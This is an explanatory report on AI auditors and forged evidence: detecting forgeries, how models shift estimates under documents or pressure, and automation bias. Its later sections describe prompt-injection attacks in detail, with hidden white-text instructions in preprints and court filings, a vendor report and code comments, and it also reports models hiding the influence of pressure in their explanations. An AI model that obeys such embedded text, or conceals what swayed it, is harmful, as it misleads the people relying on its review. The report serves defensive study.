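People were the best judges of appearance, rating genuine receipts an average of 1.87 points higher than fake ones on a five-point scale, a wider gap than any model's. Claude still found more fakes than people did, and it reported that the sum was wrong on 97.2 per cent of them. That figure is the model's own assessment, and nobody checked the errors one by one.

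The comparison is unfair to the people in one respect, because nobody asked them whether a receipt was fake or told them to add up the items. The researchers instead counted any rating of 3 or below as a vote for fake, and the typical rating took 14 seconds. An accounts clerk with a calculator might do considerably better. Some of the fakes had placeholder addresses such as "Anytown, USA", which a real forger would probably fix.

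Grok 4 found almost every fake, but only because it called nearly everything fake. Claude's false alarm rate was much lower, but even that would cause trouble in ordinary work, where few documents are forged. Suppose 10 of 1,000 expense receipts are fake. At the rates in the table, Claude would find all or nearly all of them but would also flag about 69 genuine ones, so roughly seven of every eight flags would be wrong. That error rate is manageable if reviewers respond to a flag by requesting the card statement, but not if they treat it as grounds for an accusation.

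GPT-4o's failure on AIForge-Doc and Claude's success here are compatible. Most of the invented receipts had several faults, whereas each AIForge-Doc image had one altered field, often a telephone number or date that is not part of any sum. The models also differed. The models and image generators are all old now, so the exact scores are a poor guide to today's best forgers and detectors.

Some practitioners are less worried. In November 2025, ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, quoted one who had "yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me". However, he would not know about any that had fooled him. His broader point, that AI receipts are mainly a danger where managers approve claims without checking them, fits the experiments better. Many expense claims don't get the few moments of attention needed to check a sum or an address.

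### What the file can reveal

When the reviewer has the original PDF, software can examine how the file was made. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (2026) describes a system that combines checks on metadata, fonts, images, objects laid over the page and other features into a single risk score. Its developers tried it on real medical certificates.

It is hard to decide what counts as abnormal. A second revision may mean that someone changed a date, or that the issuer adds its digital signature after creating the file. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a "fingerprint" from each issuer's genuine documents. The fingerprint includes the software and fonts the issuer uses, how many revisions are normal, and where the QR code should lead. The system then compares a new file with the fingerprint of its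 supposed issuer.

They tested the idea on sick-leave certificates from two made-up issuers, forging each of 60 certificates in six ways. With the fingerprints, the system flagged all 300 forgeries made by the five simpler methods and none of the 60 genuine certificates. It caught none of the 60 forgeries made by the sixth method, in which the forger kept to the structure the system expected. Without the fingerprints, genuine and forged files all got the same score.

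The perfect figures are less impressive than they look because the rules are fixed and the certificates within each group were built alike, so testing 60 files was almost like testing one file 60 times. Real issuers also change their software, and each change can make genuine documents look wrong until someone updates the fingerprint. An auditor would need trustworthy samples from every bank and supplier whose documents it checks. That is realistic for a health insurer that sees thousands of certificates from the same few platforms, but less so for an auditor with one invoice from a small foreign supplier.

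The loan experiment included accidental clues of this kind. Some altered pay stubs still had the original owner's name in their bookmarks, and two filenames contained leftover identifying details. No reviewer mentioned either, though their PDF viewers may not have displayed the bookmarks. A program that read the whole file could have compared those names with the applicant's.

### Why an identity card is harder to forge than a bank statement

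Identity documents are a partial exception. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested a range of public image generators and examined the results as a document specialist would. The generators imitated the layout, colours and general appearance of a card, but they smoothed over fine security patterns, distorted tiny lettering and produced portraits that looked like digital photographs instead of laser engravings. Vinogradov concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that would survive expert examination.

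His study is qualitative. One person chose and judged the examples, used the generators without special adjustment, and did not measure how many forgeries would pass a real check. He also notes that forged or manipulated identity documents have passed some companies' checks, which suggests those checks relied too much on general appearance.

A genuine identity card is made of particular materials, with inks that glitter and holograms that change as the card tilts. An image generator can draw a hologram from one angle, but the forger still has no physical card to tilt. A genuine bank statement, however, may have only ever existed as a file, and anyone with suitable software can produce a file with the same fonts, layout and text. Unless the bank has added a digital signature, a forged statement can be physically as good as the real one.

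Physical features help only when the reviewer can examine them. A blurred or compressed photograph hides the fine detail that Vinogradov relied on, and a flat scan of a card cannot show how its hologram moves. A short video of the card being tilted recovers some of this evidence, but asking for one makes no sense when the document is a PDF invoice.

### Which clues are likely to last

Visual traces are probably the least dependable sign of forgery in the long run. Detectors can learn the traces of a particular generator, but new generators keep appearing. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the tools available on 1 October 2026, already lists a successor to GPT-Image-2. Some of the models it covers can run on a forger's own computer, where no company can block their use by suspending an account. A visual detector is still worth running because it is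 cheap and some forgers are careless, but a clean result is weak evidence that a document is genuine.

Checking a file's structure should remain useful for longer where the reviewer receives original files and knows how the issuer normally produces them. It mostly catches people who use whatever editing program is at hand. A forger who understands the issuer's software can reproduce the expected structure, and one who submits a scan leaves little structure to examine.

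Errors inside a single document will become rarer. Zhang and colleagues expect bad arithmetic to become less useful for detecting forgeries as image models improve, and a forger can already check a receipt's total with a calculator. When the researchers ignored detections based on arithmetic alone, Claude's overall score fell only from 0.975 to 0.918, largely because it could still find wrong addresses and goods the shop was unlikely to sell. But some image generators can now search the web while making an image, which makes it easier to include a correct address.

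Contradictions between documents should remain a useful sign of forgery the longest, especially when the forger does not control all of the documents. In the loan experiment, the forger supplied the whole package and could have made every identifier agree. AI makes this easier, since a program that compares 47 files for a reviewer can do the same for the forger beforehand. But if an auditor already holds last year's statement from the bank, or a delivery record from an independent haulier, a new forgery has to agree with a record that the forger cannot change and may never have seen.

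## How AI auditors weigh false but plausible evidence

Once a forged document has passed inspection, the harm it does depends on how much weight the auditor gives it. Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates, such as how much of its customers' debt it will never collect, and an auditor who receives a new document has to decide how much to change them. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) measured how much AI models change their estimates. The experiment gives a good idea of how much a forgery could change an AI auditor's estimate, although it did not involve forgeries.

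### What three documents from management can do

Wang gave twelve model settings the role of a senior associate, an experienced junior auditor, on the audit of a fictional manufacturer. A setting is one model at one level of reasoning effort, so OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol counts three times. The six cases covered the company's allowance for unpaid customer debts, its reserve for obsolete stock and its reserve for warranty claims. In each case, management had recorded less than the audit team expected, which makes profits look higher.

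In one case, management recorded an $850,000 allowance for bad debts. The audit team applied the previous year's rates to the current figures and expected between $1.9 million and $2 million. The model read the figures, the team's expectation and management's explanation for the gap, then gave its own estimate. In half the trials, it also received three documents from management supporting the explanation: a signed agreement, a schedule of events after the year end and an approval memo. Wang put every estimate on a scale where 0 is management's figure and 100 is the midpoint of the team's expectation, so 50 in this case would mean $1.4 million.

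| Model setting | Average estimate, explanation alone | Average estimate, with three documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 100 | 71 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 83 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning off | 97 | 88 |

With the explanation alone, the averages in all twelve settings stayed between 83 and 100. Auditing standards call for this response to an unsupported explanation. The documents lowered the average in every setting, and the drop was statistically significant in all but one. If GPT-6 Astra's average of 30 applied to the bad-debt case, its estimate would be $1.18 million, about $770,000 below the midpoint of the audit team's expected range. Individual answers varied considerably around these averages.

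Within the GPT-6 and Claude families, the larger models moved further. Wang does not interpret these differences. Stronger models may make fuller use of the evidence they receive, which helps only if the evidence is true.

The models had reason to change their estimates, since nothing suggested that the documents were false and a signed agreement can justify a lower allowance. Wang also did not define a correct estimate, so the results measure changes in the estimates, not their accuracy. But they show how much of the conclusion depended on the documents being authentic. A forgery with the same wording would presumably have had the same effect, because the models would have read the same text.

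A real audit might still have corrected the estimate. The models could choose further procedures from a menu that included confirming balances or commitments with third parties, but they could not carry them out. Wang analysed how the estimates changed but not which procedures the models selected.

### Pressure without evidence

In the second part of the experiment, the model received a message from the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The sender called the model's estimate too high or too low, said that no further information was available and asked the model to reconsider. The table gives the share of trials in which the model changed its estimate after a "too high" message, which pushed the model towards management's figure.

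| Model setting | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75% | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% | 56% | 64% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 100% | 53% | 94% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning on | 92% | 83% | 97% | 33% |

Some of this is ordinary variation. When the message merely asked for confirmation, Qwen changed its estimate in 44 per cent of trials and Haiku in 25 per cent.

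The GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never gave the CFO a lower estimate. When the CFO also hinted at a job with the client, GPT-6 Astra referred the matter to a superior every time, and Opus did so in 97 per cent of trials. Sonnet usually called the hint a threat to its independence but referred the matter to a superior in only 19 per cent of trials.

In the experiment, telling Opus that its estimate was too high had no effect, but a dishonest client could lower the average estimate from 93 to 44 by supplying three documents. Resistance to unsupported opinion is useful in an auditor, but it doesn't protect against a client who can forge the support. The CFO in Wang's experiment also offered no arguments, whereas a real CFO surely would.

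Colleagues influenced the models more. The partner's challenges shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of the twelve settings, and the fellow associate's in seven. Estimates from the GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost only upwards, towards the more cautious figure, while those from Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved in both directions. When a GPT-6 or Opus estimate rose, it usually returned to about the audit team's expectation. A sceptical partner could therefore sometimes undo the effect of management's documents just by stating an opinion. That would help if the documents were forged, but if they were genuine, the model would be discarding good evidence for no reason.

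An unsupported opinion may also sway a model without leaving a trace in its explanation. Models that changed their estimates usually reworked the new figure from the case materials, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the person who had objected, so someone reading the final explanation would see what looked like independent reasoning. Wang suggests keeping the whole exchange on file and telling models to treat an unsupported challenge as a request for evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether that instruction works.

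### How human auditors respond to pressure

Wang tested only models and compared the results with earlier experiments on auditors. In one by Lord and DeZoort (2001), a superior's instruction made auditors more willing to sign off on a materially misstated balance, but pressure from peers had no significant effect. Wang's models responded to both kinds of pressure. The peer results are hard to compare, however, because the pressure in the earlier experiment came from what colleagues seemed to think was normal, while in Wang's it came from an associate's explicit request.

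Clients have swayed human auditors more than the CFO swayed most of these models. Hatfield, Jackson and Vandervelde found in 2011 that client pressure reduced the corrections auditors proposed. But this effect seems to have a limit, because in a 2017 experiment by Koch and Salterio, excessive pressure led some auditors to propose larger corrections. Career concerns also have mixed effects, and one recent study found they made auditors more cautious about important clients.

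Together, the experiments suggest that clients can influence today's leading models less easily than people, at least by simply disagreeing. The tasks differed too much for a precise comparison. There is also no comparable figure for the three documents' effect on people, so it is unknown whether experienced auditors would have changed their judgments less.

### Claims the model cannot check, and claims it does not check

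A study of sales calls appears to contradict Wang's finding that models resist unsupported claims. Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, asked seven models to judge from call transcripts whether a customer's order was acceptable. In 31 cases, the sales representative falsely said that the order fitted the customer's budget or that the company could install it in time. The models accepted the false claims in 87 to 97 per cent of these cases, and newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 did no better than GPT-4o.

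This is probably because Wang's models had a competing figure, the audit team's expectation, while Balakavi's had only the transcript. They did not see the price list and installation policy, which would have exposed the false claims. When given these records, older models became too suspicious. GPT-4o mini's share of fully correct answers fell from 41 to 18 per cent, largely because it objected to orders that were fine. Claude Sonnet 5 did much better with the catalogue, reaching 76 per cent when asked a set of narrower questions. Balakavi works for a small company, AmpUp. The 31 cases are too few for precise rates.

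Models can also accept a false claim when they have the evidence to disprove it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in 916 pairs of program functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The models also read notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified to describe a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing one as missing (a false alarm). The models could have disproved either kind by reading the code.

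In an experiment on code, false assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. This imbalance is worrying for audits because most forged evidence there is an assurance, such as a fake bank letter stating that money exists or an invented access review stating that a manager checked the accounts. The size of the effect may not carry over from code to audits.

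Warnings in the instructions did not reliably help. A more successful method had the model first check each note against the code in a separate step, then gave it the list of notes that had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model improved only half as much, and that gain could have been chance. The method also needs something trustworthy to check against. The code served that purpose in Liu and Gao's experiment, but an auditor's file may contain nothing equivalent for a bank letter.

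A model may also identify the more reliable source without acting on that judgement. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources with different track records, then swapped the track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5 per cent of the time, but the swap had no effect on which report it accepted. GPT-6 Sol always identified the more reliable source and always followed it. Claude Opus 4.7 identified it in almost 99 per cent of cases, but the swap shifted its choices by only 33 percentage points. Asking an AI auditor to state the ranking of evidence is therefore a poor test of whether it applies that ranking.

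*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a realistic audit exercise. It tested eleven models on workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their tests and conclusions, for fictional companies with an average of 179 files each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met every grading criterion in 69 per cent of attempts. Auditors who examined the failures found that models sometimes checked customer debts against a cash report prepared by the client when they should have used a bank statement. When required information was missing, models also documented work from whatever was available instead of leaving the item open, which the Cantor case showed can be the best protection against a convincing excuse. The study does not give a rate for either failure, and some of its authors work for Modus, an audit company.

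### Misleading reports and planted errors

A company can also mislead its auditor with a true but selective account of its performance. For example, it may attribute higher sales to strong demand and omit that it booked some of them too early. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over a company's accounts. In one task, the models judged whether passages from the original company reports were misleading. GPT-5.5 flagged 4 per cent of the 294 passages. The best performer, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning on, flagged 24.5 per cent.

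In a second task, the models saw the original figures, the later corrections and management's explanation. They rejected nearly all 34 explanations, and several models rejected every one. This fits the pattern in the sales calls, where models struggled when nothing contradicted the claim. But every passage and explanation in these two tasks was misleading, so a system that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100 per cent. The scores don't measure how often the models would accuse an honest company.

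The low score on the first task is also partly excusable because the models saw only the passages, while the people who labelled them knew from the enforcement records what the company had concealed. A human expert given only the same text might have failed to flag many of them too, but the study did not compare the models with people.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. In one example, the text reports 10.9 per cent growth while the table shows 5.7 per cent. The benchmark uses F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct. GPT-4o scored 48 out of 100 and the human reviewers scored 64.

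GPT-4o found 57 per cent of the errors that required financial reasoning, while the people found 44 per cent. But GPT-4o also raised many more false alarms, and only 28 per cent of its flags in that category were correct, compared with 85 per cent of the people's. GPT-4o had generated the planted errors itself, which may have helped it recognise them. The tests date from May 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. Planted errors are also easier to catch than a fraud in which someone has made the text and the tables agree.

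### No test yet lets an AI auditor ask for more

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what evidence the model could see. A human auditor who doubts a document can ask for the original, write to the other party or visit a warehouse. No published test appears to let an AI auditor request new evidence and receive a reply, whether genuine or forged.

Some tests let AI agents choose which evidence to examine. In the audit section of *Herculean* (2026), an agent investigates 67 problems in company filings and decides how to work through each set of six linked documents. *AUDITFLOW* (2026) lets agents decide which parts of a filing to inspect and which calculations to run. In both, the agents can choose only among records they already have. Huang and colleagues leave requests for information to future work, and Liu and colleagues list the lack of them among their benchmark's limitations.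 So there is no measurement of whether an AI auditor in EY's position would have decided to write to OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held Wirecard's money.

Search agents, which look for information before answering, are the closest substitute for AI auditors. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (November 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues placed fabricated documents among the search results of agents built on five models. Every model became less accurate. Some agents accepted the forgery as evidence, while others could not reconcile it with the genuine documents and gave up on the question.

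Those were general knowledge questions, and giving up counted as a failure. In an audit, giving up would often be the better outcome, because it leaves an unresolved conflict that a person can follow up. Whether anyone does depends on how closely people check the AI's work.

### Automation bias and the human signature

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, for example by approving a reserve that an AI auditor reduced because of forged documents. It can also lead them to miss a problem the machine did not flag, such as a forged contract that nobody opens because software scored it as low risk.

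Researchers have found that people over-rely on automated advice in several settings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which students using an automated aid in a simulated flight task followed its wrong advice and missed problems it failed to flag. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explains this over-reliance largely by how people divide their limited attention.

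*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, which is the finding most relevant to forged evidence. They were also less likely to correct one if they already had a favourable view of AI.

If Claude Opus lowers an estimate because of a signed agreement, a manager can confirm in two minutes that Opus described the agreement correctly. To find out whether the agreement is genuine, the manager has to contact the other company and perhaps wait a week. A forgery passes the quick check, and people tend to skip the slow one. The model's paperwork can also make review harder. Huang and colleagues found that models wrote too much about how they had reached an answer and stated less clearly what the evidence meant, which made them harder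 to follow.

Auditors can also be wary of AI. Wang cites a 2026 study in which auditors who felt their digital skills were being questioned discounted specialist advice that relied on AI. The safety report notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. An auditor who may lose a licence has more reason to check than a volunteer in an experiment. But none of these studies tested whether auditors would sign off an AI's conclusion that rested on forged documents.

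The FRC tells people who review AI output to be aware of automation bias, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the same of people who oversee systems it classes as high-risk. But awareness is a fairly weak remedy. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which concerns hiring software, turns Article 14 into more practical questions, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the system shows several possible answers.

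People also rely less on a machine if they have to reach their own decision before seeing its answer. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can take up scarce time, become a formality or make people more attached to their first mistaken view. A manager who independently estimates a figure from the same forged agreement may also reach the same wrong answer as the AI, and then feel more confident in it.

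A second AI reviewer has the same limitation if it reads only what the first one read. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied an archive search system whose tools left out important facts. One returned the message "found 20" when 4,772 documents matched, because it could return only 20. Jeffries wrote false answers that relied on such omissions and asked three AI verifiers whether the tool's output supported them. For three of the four types of omission, the verifiers accepted the false answers all 90 times. When the output included the missing facts, they rejected the same answers all 90 times. A manager who signs after reading only the AI's summary and the client's documents is in the same position as the verifiers with the incomplete output.

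## Evidence that gives instructions to the AI reader

A forged bank letter can mislead any person or machine that believes it. But a document can also contain instructions for an AI reader, such as to report that everything is in order. These embedded instructions are a form of prompt injection, the general name for attacks that slip commands into what a language model reads. Human auditors face nothing quite like this, because an accountant who found a line in a contract telling them to skip the payment terms would read those terms more closely and ask who wrote the line.

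Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, draw the same distinction for investigators who use AI to examine seized phones and computers. A suspect can alter the content of the evidence, which may mislead any reader, or plant an instruction that only the model will follow. In one demonstration, text planted on a seized device changed the conclusion that an AI assistant reported.

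### Why a model may obey a document

When an AI auditor reads a contract, its software first joins the developer's instructions and the contract into one long text. The instructions come first and might be to list the payment terms and flag anything unusual. The model breaks the whole text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces an answer that depends on every token. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law-firm alert by Bush and Gray, describes this as a single stream with no enforced boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted material.

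Older software can enforce such a boundary. A well-written program passes a customer's name to a database as data, so the database stores the name even if it looks like a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can put markers around the contract and train the model to prioritize the developers' instructions, which makes it less likely to follow instructions in the contract. But this is a learned tendency, so it varies between models and can fail.

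### The perception gap

People, document software and language models can receive different content from the same file, a difference that Breitinger and colleagues call the perception gap. White text on a white page is the standard example. A person sees blank paper, but the software that extracts the file's text ignores colour and passes the words to the model. Conversely, a person can read the words in a picture, but a text-only model never receives them.

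In 2025, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned courts that an AI assistant reads a brief's full text layer, so one party could give the court's tool guidance that the judge never sees (quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, 2026). Similarly, an audit manager who checks an AI's summary against the visible pages of a contract may confirm every point without finding out why the model left something out.

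### Research papers that asked for good reviews

Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (July 2025) reported hidden prompts in research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The papers were preprints, which authors post online before formal peer review. The prompts contained instructions for AI tools to give a favourable review or not to mention weaknesses.

Authors reacted differently when the hidden text was discovered. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, a commentary that counts 18 such manuscripts, reports that one author planned to withdraw the affected paper while another defended the practice as a test of whether reviewers were following the rules. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* notes that some said they were countering reviewers who relied on AI. This defence would be more convincing if the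 hidden text had asked for something harmless but recognisable, such as an unusual word in the review, because a request for praise benefits the author whenever a reviewer's AI follows it.

According to Academica, *Nature* found it unclear how often AI reviewers act on instructions embedded in a document. An experimental study by Keuper, cited in Thornton's *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026), found that simple embedded instructions could bias AI-written reviews in up to 100 per cent of cases.

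### Court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

On 12 May 2026 a court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500) for hiding a command to an AI in a worker's claim. Brazil's labour courts use an AI tool called Galileu to help judges draft decisions, and Bush and Gray say that it detected the hidden text and blocked it. They call the fine the first reported court penalty for prompt injection. The judge held that the lawyers had breached their duty of good faith by inserting the command, whether or not it worked.

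The text may have been aimed at the employer's lawyers as well as the judge's assistant. According to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), it was meant to produce a superficial defence that left the supporting documents unchallenged. The text would have been most useful for this if the employer's lawyers had fed the claim to their own AI. But the employer was in default, according to an article from the Mato Grosso bar association, OAB-MT, and the worker won part of the claim.

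A second ruling, by the labour appeals court in Bahia, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, describes the discovery in more detail. Galileu flagged an anomalous command in an appeal dated 6 May 2026. Staff copied the appeal into a word processor, where they could see the hidden sentence, and the court's technology department confirmed it. The court fined the lawyer 10 per cent of the value of the case plus R$30,000, and referred him to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors. A majority declined to punish the client, who had played no part in it. The judges then disregarded the hidden text, decided the appeal on the evidence and awarded the client overtime pay.

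Other Brazilian cases had not reached a finding when they were reported. A São Paulo judge ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a claim (Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, *Prompt injection em petições judiciais*, 2026). In Rondônia, the bar suspended a lawyer while it investigated a similar allegation (Rondônia Dinâmica, *OAB RO afasta cautelarmente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*, 2026).

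In Connecticut, a man suing a medical group without a lawyer filed a motion in July 2026 with tiny white text telling any AI model to agree with him and help reverse a clerk's decision. Judge Walter Spader discovered the text after noticing odd white space while reading the motion on paper (Bush and Gray, 2026, *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*). His court did not use AI to process documents, so there was no AI for the text to influence, but he still sanctioned the plaintiff on 6 August. Spader reasoned that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote" (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*).

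The plaintiff said he had been auditing the court's systems. He told Koebler that if the court used no AI, nothing would happen, and if it did, the audit would have served its purpose. He didn't mention that an AI tool might follow the text without anyone noticing, which could have won him a ruling he wasn't entitled to.

In all these court cases, someone or something noticed the text. An instruction that worked unnoticed would not be on the list, so the cases cannot show how often the method succeeds.

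### A report that recommended its own publisher

The nearest public example to ordinary business evidence is a report by the company RWA.io on tokenised bank deposits (deposits recorded on a blockchain). Pilsoo Kim, a Korean researcher, converted the report to plain text for a database and found instructions for AI tools to present RWA.io as the leading platform. Readers of the PDF could not see these instructions.

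In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin describes uploading the report to four chatbots and asking each for the leading source or recommended solution in the field. SuperGrok and ChatGPT named RWA.io. Claude also named it, but warned that the file contained hidden instructions to promote the company. Gemini named a different platform. Turrin concluded that the hidden instructions had deceived two of the four chatbots.

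Turrin asked one question once, in words chosen to match the hidden text. Turrin did not try a copy of the report without that text, and a chatbot might name RWA.io simply because RWA.io published the report. Claude's answer is the most useful of the four because its warning lets readers discount the recommendation.

RWA.io's chief executive said the company had not known about the passages and was looking for their source. Turrin suspects that someone hired to edit or format the report inserted them. If that is right, a company can give its auditor a file with embedded instructions without intending to deceive anyone. An auditor who finds hidden text should ask who prepared the file before drawing conclusions about management.

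### Do planted notes change an AI auditor's verdict?

The best measurements come from software review, where models look for flaws or malicious behaviour in program code. Code can contain comments, which a computer ignores when it runs the program but a reviewer can read. A dishonest programmer can use comments to address the reviewer.

Thornton tested eight models on 100 short programs, each with one known security flaw. Some versions had comments falsely claiming that a security team had already approved the code, and some of these comments also told the reader not to report the flaw. The comments had little effect. Detection rates changed by −5 to +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

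Thornton's explanation is that the flaw could be checked, because it remained visible in the code whatever the comment claimed. The quality of a research paper, however, is a matter of judgement, so an AI reviewer has less evidence to weigh against an instruction. On this reasoning, an AI auditor should resist a note claiming that someone has already checked a total if it can add up the figures itself. It would have less protection against a note about the quality of a company's controls.

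However, Thornton fixed the comments in his test in advance and did not study attackers who adjust their wording to a particular model. *ALIBI* (2026) studied such attackers and found that comments adapted to the detector consistently suppressed correct reports of flaws. False notes from an analysis tool also lowered detection in Liu and Gao's experiment, perhaps because models weight a tool's output more heavily than a programmer's remark.

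In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its network that contained thousands of lines addressed to an AI auditor, assuring it that the code was safe. For *Adversarial deception* (2026), its researchers then added similar notices to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models on them. When the notices made up a very small part of the file, the models detected just over half of the scripts on average, compared with about two thirds without notices. When the notices filled much of the file, the models detected nearly every script, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious.

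File size may explain part of this pattern. A few notices make up a smaller share of a large file, and the models did badly on large files anyway, catching fewer than one in five of the biggest scripts. But one cheaper model also fell from 90 to 67 per cent with a modest number of notices, which is better evidence that the notices themselves can work. The result for large files also matters for audits, because a company can hide an awkward contract among thousands of harmless ones without addressing the AI.

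Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code, but Thornton found that this made weaker models miss more flaws because honest comments had been helping them. He got the best results by having the model verify the findings of a conventional code scanner. This raised detection to 96.9 per cent and recovered 47 per cent of the flaws that models had missed.

### Why a filter for commands misses a false statement

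One type of defence looks for text meant to take control of the model. DataSentinel, a detector that Breitinger and colleagues describe, gives a model an instruction and flags any document that makes the model abandon it. By design, it doesn't flag a forged letter stating that an account holds €40 million, because the letter contains no command.

Filters that look for the wording of commands have another problem in audits, because honest business documents often contain instructions. A loan agreement requires the borrower to supply accounts each quarter, a security policy requires staff to lock their screens, and in a confirmation request the auditor tells the bank to reply directly. A crude filter could flag all three documents and still fail to flag the forged letter.

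False statements may also be a more common problem than commands, judging by job applications. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, about 1 per cent of which contained hidden text. In more than 90 per cent of those, the hidden text consisted of invented skills, jobs or qualifications rather than commands.

### What the defences can stop

Three other defences limit what an embedded instruction can achieve, but none can tell whether an ordinary visible statement is true.

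| What the document contains | Marking untrusted text | Comparing the page with the extracted text | Restricting what the model may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Makes obedience less likely | Can reveal it | Limits the damage |
| Visible instruction | Makes obedience less likely | No help | Limits the damage |
| Hidden false fact | No help | Can reveal it | Little help |
| Visible false fact | No help | No help | Little help |

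Marking means labelling everything from the document so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. In a 2024 study by Hines and colleagues, which Breitinger and colleagues cite, this cut the success rate of attacks from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. But an attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. A simpler version is to tell the model to ignore commands in the documents. CIJMG, a centre for the courts of Minas Gerais, offers judges such a prompt in *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). The model may still ignore this warning, because it is only more text in the same stream as the documents.

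Software can compare the page with the extracted text by producing an image of each page as a person would see it and looking for words that appear only in the extracted text. Bush and Gray warn against rejecting every file that fails this check, because invisible text has legitimate uses. A scanned letter, for example, often has a hidden text layer that makes it searchable. A layer that matches the picture is not a concern, but an extra paragraph needs an explanation.

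Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, recommends in *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) that a separate system prepare each document, sending the visible text to the model and setting suspicious text aside. The system should also record where the suspicious text was and why it was removed, because silently deleting it would destroy evidence of attempted manipulation. Designers of AI auditors could use the same arrangement with few changes.

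Restricting what the model can do limits the damage from instructions that get through. A model that can only read may still reach a wrong conclusion, but one that can also send emails or change files could leak a client's data or alter the audit record. CNJ also recommends fixed formats for answers, with a page reference for each point. A model that can return only a contract's parties, dates, amounts and clause numbers cannot follow an instruction to praise the company. An instruction could still make the model omit a clause, and a person checking the references would see only the clauses it had included.

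CIJMG goes further and says that judges should never let AI weigh evidence or decide the merits of a case. A firm that applied this rule to audits would have a safer tool, but its AI could no longer reach audit judgements. A firm that wants those judgements has to rely more on human review, which CNJ warns can become a formality when there are many cases. CNJ's remedy is to show the reviewer the sources, the suspicious passages and the points on which the system was uncertain. Filtering the AI's answers is a poor substitute, because a summary shaped by a hidden instruction can still look impartial.

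## Repeated attempts, shared errors and the value of agreeing evidence

Most of the experiments so far measured how often a reviewer misses a single forgery. A real audit involves many documents, often several reviewers, and sometimes a forger who can try more than once. Forgers will fool an AI auditor more often than a person if they can practise on a copy of it, or if the audit firm counts several similar models as separate checks. They will fool it less often if the fraud runs through more records than a person could read and some of those records conflict. The worked examples below show this with simple probability. Their inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them in real audits.

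### What one passing document is worth

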